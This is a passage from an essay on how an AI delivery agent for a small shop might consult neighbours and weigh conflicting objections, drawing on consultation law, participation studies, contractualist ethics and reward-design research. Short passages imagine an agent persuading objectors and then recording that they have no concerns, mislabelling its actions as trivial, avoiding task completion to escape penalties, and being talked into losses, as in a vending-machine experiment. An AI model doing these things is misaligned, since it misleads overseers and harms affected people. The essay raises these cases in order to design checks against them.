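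The court held that Suriname must always consult the Saramaka about development on their territory, starting early and aiming for agreement. For large projects with a major impact, it must also obtain their free, prior and informed consent. A later judgment in the case, published by the human rights organisation CEJIL, confirms that the duty to obtain consent depends on how great the impact would be.

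A right to be consulted therefore obliges the decision-maker to inform people, listen to them and try in good faith to reach agreement, but the project may still go ahead without agreement. A right to refuse lets people stop the project. For individuals, which right applies does not always depend on the size of the effect. The traveller could refuse to let the shop's driver take a harmless short cut across the garden, because it is the traveller's garden. As the shop's neighbour, the traveller could also reasonably expect the shop to ask about a noisy delivery at 8 a.m., but not to cancel it on request.

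The IFC requires indigenous peoples' consent in certain cases, such as when a project would harm land they traditionally own or use, or would force them to move from it. The client has to negotiate in good faith and document the agreement. A community can consent even if some of its members explicitly disagree. This rule is reasonable for people who hold land in common and have their own ways of making decisions about it. The residents of the shop's street don't own their sleep in common, so if forty households voted for the lorries and ten against, the shop still wouldn't have permission from the ten.

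A right to refuse can be ignored even after it has been won. Both ENDS, a Dutch environmental organisation, reported in *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* that, a decade after the judgment, Suriname was still neither seeking consent nor carrying out the assessments.

### The American and European rules in late 2026

American federal agencies must prepare a detailed statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Smaller actions need a shorter assessment. Agencies can create *categorical exclusions* for kinds of action that normally have no significant effect, such as routine repairs, and those actions need neither document.

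From 1978, most of the detail came from regulations by the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the President. The Council withdrew them in February 2025, after President Trump revoked the executive order it had relied on for authority to issue them. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The Act remains in force. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and many agencies rewrote theirs in 2025. An agency that plans a full statement must still ask the public for comments at the outset, but it now has more say over how much it consults after that.

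The Supreme Court also made assessments harder to challenge. In May 2025 it ruled 8–0 that judges must defer substantially to agencies in these cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The agency that approved a railway from Utah's oil fields did not have to study separate projects at either end of the line, such as new drilling and refining. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, calls the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The Act requires agencies to consider environmental harm, but not to give it any particular weight. In September 2025 the Council issued non-binding guidance telling agencies to consider only the "proposed action at hand", as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* reports.

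An agent that copied this narrower scope could leave out the haulage company's depot, but it would still have to count the fuel, because Kavanaugh accepted that a project's own pollution may count even if it appears later or somewhere else. But the Court was deciding how closely judges should check an agency's work. The shop's agent is doing the work itself and can ask the haulage company about the depot in one email.

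As adopted in 2024, Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most of the high-risk AI systems the Act lists. These include systems that decide who receives welfare benefits or a place at a school. Any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to price their life or health insurance, has the same duty.

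These deployers must identify the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected in that setting, and the specific harms they might suffer. They must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain, and then notify a regulator. A council using AI to detect benefit fraud would therefore have to consider claimants' children as well as claimants. But Article 27 does not require the council to speak to any of them. The Act's preamble only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the groups affected. European data protection law goes slightly further by requiring organisations to seek people's views on risky uses of their data "where appropriate".

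Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems that summer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to the uses covered by Article 27, so in late 2026 no deployer has to carry out the assessment yet. Many agents will never need one, because agents do not automatically count as high-risk (Gardhouse et al., 2026), and a grocer's delivery agent almost certainly would not.

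### Who takes part, and what difference it makes

The people who reply to a consultation may not resemble the people affected. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick collected the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), they matched thousands of comments about new housing to voter records. Roughly 73% of the speakers owned their homes, compared with 46% of registered voters. Speakers were also older and more likely to be men. About 63% of the comments opposed the housing and 15% supported it, although a majority of the state's voters voted in 2010 to keep a law that makes affordable housing easier to build.

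Under-reporting usually leads a city to underestimate people's problems, but the people missing from the Boston meetings would probably have been more favourable to the projects. Many of those who would have lived in the new homes lived elsewhere and may not have known the homes were planned. A meeting about the shop's lorries could mislead the agent in either direction. It might attract a few retired homeowners who dislike all traffic and miss the customers who want fresh bread at seven. It might also miss the tenant who would lose the most sleep, because he or she works in the evenings.

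Easier access may not solve this. When the pandemic moved such meetings online, Einstein, Glick, Palmer and a colleague found that the people who spoke were about as unrepresentative as before. An agent could get more representative answers by choosing ten of the fifty households at random and having someone visit each one until it answers. If ten households on the street mind the lorries, there is only about an 8% chance that the visits miss all of them. The answers would also show roughly how many households mind, which replies to a leaflet cannot. But if only one household includes someone whom the exhaust could seriously harm, ten visits would miss it 80% of the time. The agent should therefore still send every household a leaflet that asks about illness.

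Taking part in a consultation is worth more if it can change the outcome. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined over 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit businesses that had commented, but not to suit other commenters. The study doesn't prove that the comments caused the changes, because businesses may have offered better evidence or the agencies may have already favored them. But it gives a reason to doubt that an agency will give equal attention to everyone it invites to comment.

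Sometimes comments cannot change a decision. The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,385 submissions on withdrawing its regulations, of which roughly 90,000 were form letters and 457 were unique. Many warned of confusion, lawsuits or harm to public health. The Council replied that these harms were speculative, and that it had no power to keep the regulations even if the warnings were right. Only a legal argument about its authority could have persuaded it, and none did. A business owner who asks the neighbours what they think after signing a year's contract for night deliveries is in a similar position. The owner should at least tell them which parts of the plan are still open.

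Consultation can also turn into persuasion. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review of projects that invited the public to help design AI. The review found that several projects tried to "fix" participants' opinions rather than engage with them. An agent with the goal of cheap deliveries might do this very well. It could answer each objection with a friendly, tailored argument until the neighbour gave up, and then record that the neighbour had no further concerns. It would be safer for the agent to record the objection in the neighbour's own words before replying.

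### Thousands of small actions

A mining company may need to assess one mine every few years, but a busy agent may take thousands of actions a month, and residents would not tolerate a notice about each one.

The agent can instead assess each class of action once, as American agencies do when they create a categorical exclusion. The classes should be based on the actions' effects on other people, since two tasks that look alike to the shop can affect the neighbours very differently. Moving a delivery from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m. takes the same few clicks as moving it from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m., but it could wake the neighbours.

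| Class of action | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Ordering stock or updating the shop's own records | Acts without consulting anyone |
| Moving a delivery within the hours of 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. | Acts within a daily limit on lorries |
| Starting regular deliveries at night | Assesses the plan, gives notice and waits for replies |
| Entering a neighbour's garden | Needs that neighbour's permission, except in an emergency |
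| Anything that may poison someone or cause lasting damage | Stops it if that is safe, and contacts a person at once |

An exemption for trivial actions has to account for their combined effect. Nobody will mind one delivery van idling for three minutes, but forty a day will produce two hours of fumes. The agent should keep a running total for each class of action and reassess the class when its total passes a limit. It should also set the exemption aside in unusual circumstances, as American agencies do with their exclusions. For example, a delivery at 10 a.m. is normally harmless, but perhaps not on the morning of a funeral next door.

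An agent with a deadline has a reason to call its actions trivial, so somebody else should approve the classes of exempt actions and check how the agent uses them. The checks can be quick. If 5% of the exempt actions deserved more attention, someone who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A company that supplies the same agent to a thousand shops could do much of the assessment centrally. For example, it could study the exhaust from a standard cooling unit once, and each shop would then only have to find out who lives downwind.

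Any notice needs a reply channel that reaches somebody with the power to change the plan. The owner can test the channel by having a friend ring with a made-up complaint and checking that it appears in the log. Without such a test, there is only the agent's word that the log would record a complaint. Under OpenAI's rules, the owner must also authorise the agent before it contacts the neighbours.

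Replies such as refusals, reports of illness and demands for money should go straight to a person, because the agent may handle them badly even if it means well. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it failed to recognise when they were exploiting its prices. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. A neighbour with a persuasive story could probably get an agent like this to pay for far more than the night's sleep they had lost. An agent told to resist such stories might turn away someone who was really ill.

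But if the agent refers every reply to the owner, the owner will soon start approving its suggestions without reading them. The agent can answer simple questions itself, such as when the lorries will start, and refer only the replies that could change the plan.

Consultation may be too slow and may exhaust the people it is meant to protect, which is a strong objection to consulting them about single actions. If the agent took 3,000 actions a month and asked all fifty households about each one, at a minute per question, answering would take them 2,500 hours a month in total. Reading a single five-minute leaflet about night deliveries would take them about four hours in total. Waiting two weeks for replies would delay the night schedule by ten weeknights. At £30 a night, that would cost the shop £300, or about 4% of the schedule's first-year savings.

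Neighbours could still tire of notices if every business on the street had an agent. People who receive a notice each week will stop reading them, and the senders will then learn very little from their silence. The businesses could combine their notices into one monthly message, or agree on shared noise limits so that most plans need no notice. An agent should also not consult people when nothing they could say would change what it does. In an emergency, it should act first and explain afterwards. If the effects are small and brief, it can skip the notice and do what it reasonably can to reduce the disturbance, but it should not then claim to have consulted the neighbours.

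### Assessing the night deliveries

Suppose it is April, and the owner wants deliveries at 2 a.m. from 1 June. The shop has not yet bought the diesel cooling unit or signed anything with the haulage company. Regular noise at night puts the plan in a class that needs an assessment, so the agent asks the owner to let it write to the street's residents and to send someone to visit ten households.

The agent lists the lorries, their route, the depot, the cooling unit and its fuel tank. Before anything changes, the owner pays for a soil sample and has someone measure the noise outside the nearest bedrooms at 2 a.m. The manufacturer's figures and the usual wind direction suggest that exhaust will reach the houses at numbers 4 to 8. The agent lists everyone who lives there, including the daughter who could not sue, and adds a line for people who may live beside the yard later. Simulated residents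 might help the agent find questions for the leaflet, but it needs the real residents to answer them.

The leaflet goes out on 1 May, with replies due by the 15th. It describes the noise and the exhaust separately, names a person at the shop to ring, and explains that the owner has not yet decided on the hour or the cooling unit. Suppose seven households reply. One resident at number 6 has asthma. The neighbour whom the lorries would wake says no, and says the reversing alarm would be the worst part. Two others want the earlier bread. Of the ten households chosen for a visit, three that had not replied dislike the idea, and one of them had assumed the shop would go ahead regardless. Nobody answers at the traveller's house. A friend explains that the traveller is abroad until the end of June, and the agent records the traveller as not reached.

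These replies change the plan. The owner rents an electric cooling unit, which costs more but removes both the exhaust and the fuel tank. This also keeps the soil clean for the children who will later live beside the yard, although nobody could ask for their views. The drivers will enter the yard forwards and turn off their engines. On 20 May the agent sends every household a short summary of the replies, without names, and of what the owner has changed in response. The owner also decides to try the schedule for four weeks before signing a longer contract, so the traveller will be home before the shop is committed.

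During the trial, a sound meter records each delivery, and the agent compares the readings with those from April. If a driver leaves an engine running, the agent can raise it with the haulage company the next morning without waiting for a neighbour to ring. The telephone line stays open, and the owner's friend tests it again in June.

The neighbour woken by the deliveries still objects. The shop consulted them but didn't give them a veto, so the owner must now decide whether cheaper deliveries justify waking them, and explain the decision to them.

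## How to weigh objections that conflict

The shop's owner got a list of objections from the consultation but no way to decide between them. The woken neighbour wants quiet, two households want earlier bread, and the owner wants lower costs. An agent that recommends a decision needs a rule for comparing one person's loss with other people's gains, and the usual rules give different answers even in simple cases.

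### Two ways to run a cooling unit

Suppose the shop had kept the diesel cooling unit. Option A runs it all night. Option B switches it off early, so some of the stock spoils. The neighbour who breathes the exhaust still does not know about it. These made-up figures give each party's gain or loss in pounds a week, compared with not running the unit.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | +100 | +80 |
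| Fifty customers | +1 each | 0 |
| The neighbour | −30 | −2 |
| Sum | 120 | 78 |

An agent that adds everything up will choose A because of the customers. If it counted only the shop and the neighbour, it would choose B by 78 to 70, but A comes out ahead once more than eight customers gain a pound each.

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a related test, which a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full, whether or not they do. Both options pass because the winners gain £150 under A and £80 under B, far more than the neighbour loses. In the brick-kiln case, Baron Bramwell thought such winners should actually compensate the losers.

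A unanimity rule allows only changes that leave nobody worse off. Neither option passes, because the neighbour loses a little even under B. Either would pass if the shop actually paid the neighbour at least £30 a week under A or £2 a week under B. The agent would then have to explain what the money was for.

Another rule chooses the option whose strongest individual objection is smaller. A costs the neighbour £28 more than B does. B costs the shop £20 more than A, and each customer £1 more. The neighbour's objection is the largest, so this rule chooses B. If the agent leaves the neighbour out, nobody prefers B and the rule chooses A. Adding up everyone's gains and losses favours A either way, by £120 to £78 with the neighbour and by £150 to £80 without. If an agent used the sum, someone who checked only its decisions would not notice that it had left the neighbour out.

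### Why bargaining gives everyone a veto

In their formal account of virtual bargaining, Levine and colleagues score an arrangement by its Nash product, which multiplies each party's gain over what they would have without an agreement. John Nash showed in 1950 that, for two people, this is the only rule that satisfies a short list of plausible conditions on a fair bargain.

With no agreement, everyone gains nothing and the product is zero. Under A, the product is 100 × 1^50 × (−30) = −3,000, so A is worse than no agreement. This matches how bargaining works, since nobody has to sign a deal that leaves them worse off than walking away. Each party therefore has a veto, however small their loss and however large the gains to others.

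The product alone doesn't guarantee the veto. If a second neighbour lost £10 under A, the two minus signs would cancel and the product would be +30,000, so an agent has to check that nobody loses before it multiplies. A single zero also makes the whole product zero. The customers gain nothing from B, so B scores the same as not running the unit, even if the shop pays the neighbour generously.

A payment can persuade the neighbour to drop a veto. Suppose only the shop and the neighbour bargain over how to share the gains, and a pound matters equally to both. Nash's rule then splits the net gain in half. They would get £35 each under A and £39 each under B, so they would agree on B.

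Who holds the veto also depends on the starting point. If the unit already runs all night, switching to B makes the neighbour £28 better off and the shop £20 worse off, so the shop has the veto. An agent that starts the unit before bargaining takes the veto from the neighbour and gives it to its principal. This neighbour doesn't know there is anything to refuse, so the veto will protect them only if the agent applies it for them.

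### What someone could reasonably reject

The strongest-objection rule is a simple version of Scanlon's contractualist test of whether somebody could reasonably reject a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that losing something under a principle is not enough to make rejecting it reasonable. If every alternative would burden somebody else more, I should withdraw my objection. The shop's owner, if reasonable, would therefore stop objecting to B on learning what A does to the neighbour.

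People may object only on their own behalf, so fifty customers who each have an objection worth £1 cannot combine them into one worth £50.

The test is what people could reasonably reject, whether or not they have rejected it, so gratuitous cruelty is unacceptable even if its victim does not object.

Objections can also be about how a principle treats someone. Suppose a lawn will survive if 90% of people keep off it. A rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk there insults everybody else, including people who would rather nobody walked on it. The shop's neighbour could object in the same way if the agent had pointed the exhaust at their house because people on that side of the street rarely complain. The figures in the table would not reflect this objection.

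### Adding up small claims

In Scanlon's best-known argument against adding up claims, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in a television station's transmitter room, and is giving him painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought it should free him at once, however many people are watching. An agent that adds up claims would leave Jones there if the audience were large enough, because enough small disappointments will outweigh any injury. If such an agent worked for a supermarket with 5,000 customers, it could justify nearly £5,000 of harm to one neighbour by saving each customer a pound.

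Refusing to add up objections is much less attractive when they are equally serious. In a case from the philosopher John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and the lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same objection to being left to drown. Comparing these objections one at a time produces a tie, and some contractualists accept that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Others reply that the lone swimmer's objection balances that of only one of the five, so tossing a coin treats the other four as if they weren't there.

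That reply breaks ties, but it doesn't help when the claims are unequal. Derek Parfit imagined that a woman called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, Blue included, live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second plan, and each of the others would lose five under the first, so a one-by-one comparison gives all the extra years to Blue. Parfit thought this was clearly wrong. He proposed adding people's claims together and giving more weight to those of people who are worse off.

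Some philosophers hold a middle position, the Relevance View, on which smaller claims can be added together against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in size. Suppose a florist shares the shop's cooling unit and would also lose £20 under B. Comparing claims one at a time still favours the neighbour, by 28 to 20. On the Relevance View, the two businesses' claims are probably close enough to combine, so together they outweigh the neighbour's, by 40 to 28, but the customers' £1 claims still don't count.

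This view gives sensible answers in both the football and lifeguard cases, but van Gils (2019) finds that no version of it works with more than two groups of competing claimants. An agent can easily face a third group. For example, if it could also move the cooling unit to the other side of the yard, it would have to consider the people living there. Van Gils would rather give up Scanlon's verdict about the match than accept a rule that covers so few cases. An agent that has to choose among many options needs a rule that covers more cases, but it should be reluctant to let small conveniences outweigh a serious injury. A compromise would be to rule out options that cause serious injuries first, then add up the objections only to the options that remain.

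### Fair treatment and the secret cigarette

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) make people's claims central to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems suitable goals and values. They reject the common views that an AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, because both give too little guidance when an AI deals with many parties and too little weight to the need to justify the AI's conduct to the people it affects. Since those people disagree about values, Gabriel and Keeling want AI systems to follow principles that result from fair processes.

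*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats alignment as an arrangement among four parties (the AI system, the user, the developer and society) and examines it one pair at a time. Gabriel, Keeling and many others had used the same four parties in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), where an agent is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. The shop's agent might favour its user over society by choosing A. It could also favour society over its user, for example by refusing to run the unit at all because B costs the neighbour £2.

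Under this account, the neighbour is owed a justification even if the owner doesn't care about the fumes. The account does not settle whether A is disproportionate. Someone who compares the strongest objections would say it is, but someone who adds up gains would disagree. The people in a fair process would have to choose between these methods, and their choice may depend on whether they include anyone like the neighbour.

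Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest centring virtual bargaining on impartial deliberation. This would help people with little bargaining power, such as the children who will live beside the yard. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) adds the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between working out a justification alone and offering it to the people affected, who can dispute it. A model that imagines their counterarguments falls between the two, but on contested ethical questions current simulations don't meet standards for deliberation and representation.

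In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme turn part of Scanlon's test into a procedure a computer can follow. The system lists each person's reasons for and against an action and gives each reason a weight. It drops reasons below a threshold and decides by the strongest one left, regardless of how many reasons are on each side. A person also cannot object solely because an action harms someone else.

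In their worked example, a household assistant knows that one partner has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell the other partner, who is now talking to it. The decision involves two values, privacy and autonomy, each with a threshold of 2.

| | Smoker | Other partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Weight of autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The smoker has a privacy objection because the information is theirs and someone else would receive it without their consent. The other partner has a reason to be told, because knowing would help them make their own choices. The smoker's 2 for autonomy supports neither side, since only the person receiving the information gains autonomy from it. The privacy objection therefore outweighs the reason to tell by 3 to 2, so the assistant keeps the secret.

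The result depends heavily on the weights. If the other partner's autonomy had a weight of 3, the two arguments would defeat each other and the system would reach no verdict. If it had a weight of 4, the system would tell. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the outcome by misstating how much they care. They expect that in practice designers would usually set the weights or the system would infer them from context. This gives people less opportunity to exaggerate, but it also means that someone else decides how much a person minds.

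The system also judges only one action at a time and cannot consider values its designers left out. It could approve forty delivery vans one by one because each van's fumes fall below the neighbour's threshold, even if their combined fumes exceed it. In the cigarette example, the designers left out health and the couple's trust in each other, either of which might matter more to the couple than privacy or autonomy.

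### Adding other people to an agent's reward

Alamdari and colleagues build the comparison into the agent's training. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose an action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to state *s*′. While the task continues, its reward is

*α*₁ · *r*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′).

When an action ends the task, the reward is

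*α*₁ · *r*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ* · *α*₂ · *F*(*s*′).

Here *r*₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, and *F* measures how well other people can expect to do in the state the agent leaves behind. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count slightly less. The "caring coefficients" *α*₁ and *α*₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own task and to other people, respectively. If *α*₂ is zero, the agent ignores other people.

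To calculate *F*, the agent needs a set of value functions. A value function *V* gives the total future reward that somebody can expect from each state, and the agent assigns each function a probability, *P*(*V*). The researchers propose three versions of *F*:

- The average is the sum of *P*(*V*) · *V*(*s*′) over all the value functions.
- The worst case is the lowest *V*(*s*′) among the functions with any probability above zero.
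- The third version penalises only losses. It averages the smaller of *V*(*s*′) and *V*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the state before the agent acted, so the agent gains nothing by making people better off than they were.

The choice of version can change the decision about the cooling unit. Suppose the shop's gain is the agent's own reward, the fifty customers and the neighbour have equal probability, and *γ* and both coefficients are 1.

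| Version of *F* | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100.4 | 80.0 | A |
| Worst case | 70 | 78 | B |
| Average of losses only | 99.4 | 80.0 | A |

With the ordinary average, the agent never chooses B, however much it cares about other people. Their average outcome is better under A, so a larger *α*₂ only makes A more attractive. The version that counts only losses chooses B once *α*₂ exceeds about 36. The worst-case version chooses B immediately, but chooses A if the designer forgets the neighbour.

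Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, simple simulations where agents move between squares. In one test, an agent cooked in a shared kitchen before somebody else used it. An agent with no added reward made a meal with peanuts and left the kitchen contaminated. An agent that planned only for its own return took one extra step to clean up, but the next cook had an allergy and still couldn't use the kitchen. The considerate agent took two extra steps to disinfect it. In another test, a tall agent that planned only for its own return put the salt on a high shelf, where a shorter cook needed an extra step to reach it. The considerate agent put the salt within the shorter cook's reach.

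A test with a doll shows how the versions of *F* differ. Six agents want to play with it, and each enters by a different door. With *α*₂ at 10, the agent using the average put the doll close to most of the others. The worst-case agent put it where the longest walk to it was as short as possible. The agent that counted only losses left it where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the six.

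Caring more about other agents did not always help. In a workshop with a single key, an agent that ignored others left with the key, so the next agent could not make anything. With a small caring coefficient, the agent returned the key, which took almost no effort. With a large one, it also fetched materials for the next agent, which took so much effort that the average reward of the two fell.

The designer can also multiply each person's losses by a separate coefficient. In the garden example, Alice loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers, and the agent loses 50 points by building a fence. When her coefficient is 10, her loss counts as 200, so the agent builds the fence. At the shop, if everyone else has a coefficient of 1, the agent chooses B only if the neighbour's coefficient exceeds 2.5.

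### What the agent must already know

Somebody has to supply the considerate agent with value functions that cover the people it will affect, though it does not need a list of their names. In most of the experiments, the agent knew for certain what the next agent wanted. If a designer has not thought of someone in the position of the neighbour who breathes the exhaust, that neighbour has no effect on the agent's reward, whatever the value of *α*₂. Alamdari and colleagues warn that inaccurate value functions could lead the agent to harm people. They also note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. If one neighbour rates a bad night as −5 and another as −500, the agent cannot tell from the numbers alone which of them suffers more.

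The method also assumes that the other agents follow fixed habits and act only after the first agent has finished. But the shop's neighbours are there the whole time, and the agent never finishes managing deliveries. A version in Alamdari and colleagues' 2021 preprint suits this situation better, because it adds other people's expected rewards at every step. This gives the agent a reason to return a borrowed tool as soon as it has finished using it, rather than at the end of its shift.

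Their 2021 preprint also has a formula that protects the worst-off person by averaging over the agent's guesses about each individual and then taking the lowest result. The worst-case *F* does not separate people from guesses, so one far-fetched guess about one neighbour, such as that a trace of exhaust would kill them, could determine everything the agent does.

In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues recast the method as pluralistic alignment, which aims to fit AI systems to people with different values. They hold that an agent should pursue its goals in ways that contribute to the welfare of the whole group, but need not conform to everyone's preferences or to social norms. To make this fairer, they suggest larger coefficients for people who expect to do worse, an idea from economists' work on inequality. If the neighbour counts three times as much as anyone else, A scores 60 and B scores 74.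 They also suggest using a voting method to combine views within each subgroup. The choice of subgroups would then matter a great deal for the shop, because fifty customers could outvote one neighbour in the same group.

### One objector and an agent that never acts

Giving everyone a veto would make most activity impossible. If lost trade counts as a loss, the rival grocer could stop the shop from ever improving. The strongest-objection rule would let the unit run under B even if the neighbour objects. The neighbour's objection to B, compared with not running the unit, is worth £2, while the shop's objection to leaving the unit off is worth £80.

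A single person can still block a great deal by having, or claiming, an extreme reaction. Scanlon addresses this by considering generic reasons, which anyone in the same position would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city that has to dig up hazardous waste. The city warns residents to stay indoors and puts up barriers, but a woman called Curious climbs over them because the warnings have made her curious. She would have been safer if officials had removed the waste secretly, but she cannot reasonably reject the warnings, because people in general have good reason to want control over the risks they face. Similarly, the shop's agent should not hide the exhaust from the whole street because one resident might panic.

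Generic reasons can include those of disabled or ill people, although they could also be defined in a way that excludes them, as the ordinary-person test in nuisance law does. For example, "anyone with asthma who lives downwind" is a general description of a position, and the agent can ask what a person in that position has reason to object to.

Risk is harder to handle. Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life, lives under a flight path and is killed by debris from a plane. Even before the accident, he seems to have a reasonable objection to flying, because it endangers him and gives him nothing in return. One reply is that Jeb benefits from a broader principle that lets everyone, including the Amish, live as they choose while imposing small risks on others. This is a fair defence of a shop that sends an ordinary lorry past a neighbour who never buys anything there, but a poor defence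 of a risk that the shop could cheaply remove.

An agent that looks only at individual risks can also overlook a serious harm. Suppose a hundred people work in a field that contains one mine. If Z disarms it, she will catch pneumonia. If she doesn't, one of the hundred will certainly suffer an injury ten times worse. Each worker has a 1% chance of that injury, so each worker's expected harm is a tenth of Z's. Z therefore has the strongest individual objection, even though somebody will suffer far more than she would if the mine is left in place. An agent could exploit this by spreading a dangerous activity over a hundred streets so that each resident's objection looked small. It should therefore also estimate how many people the whole plan will injure.

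D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that giving AI systems familiar, respectable moral rules need not make them safe. A strict ban on adding up different people's losses is one example, because it would allow an agent to impose a loss of £20 on each of a million people to spare one person a loss of £28.

An agent can avoid many objections by doing nothing, but if the cooling unit stays off, the shop loses £80 a week compared with B. Alamdari and colleagues found that their method could give an agent an incentive never to finish its task, because the penalty for leaving others badly off applies only at the end. They proved that the best policy does finish if finishing is possible, every step reduces the agent's total reward, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. A manager who judged the shop's agent only by complaints would create a similar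 incentive. Customers who would have had cheaper food may never find out what they missed, so an agent that did nothing could have no complaints logged against it.

Before choosing among these rules, the agent should look for an option that makes the choice easier. Suppose a taller exhaust pipe would cost the shop £5 a week and reduce the neighbour's loss to £2 even if the unit ran all night. The sum would rise to 143. The strongest objection to the pipe would be the shop's £5, whereas the neighbour has a £28 objection to A and the shop a £15 objection to B. If the shop also paid the neighbour £2 a week, nobody would be worse off than with no unit.

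The owner may find no such option for the night lorries. If a quiet night is worth £20 to the woken neighbour and a 2 a.m. delivery saves the shop £30, the shop has the stronger objection to changing the hour, but it should pay the neighbour £20 out of what it saves. If a quiet night is worth £50, the neighbour has the stronger objection and the lorries should come at seven. Under the strongest-objection rule, the two households that want earlier bread would change that answer only if earlier bread was worth more than £50 a night to one of them. If the owner added up the objections instead, they would change it if earlier bread was worth more than £20 a night to them together, because the shop's £30 would count on the same side.
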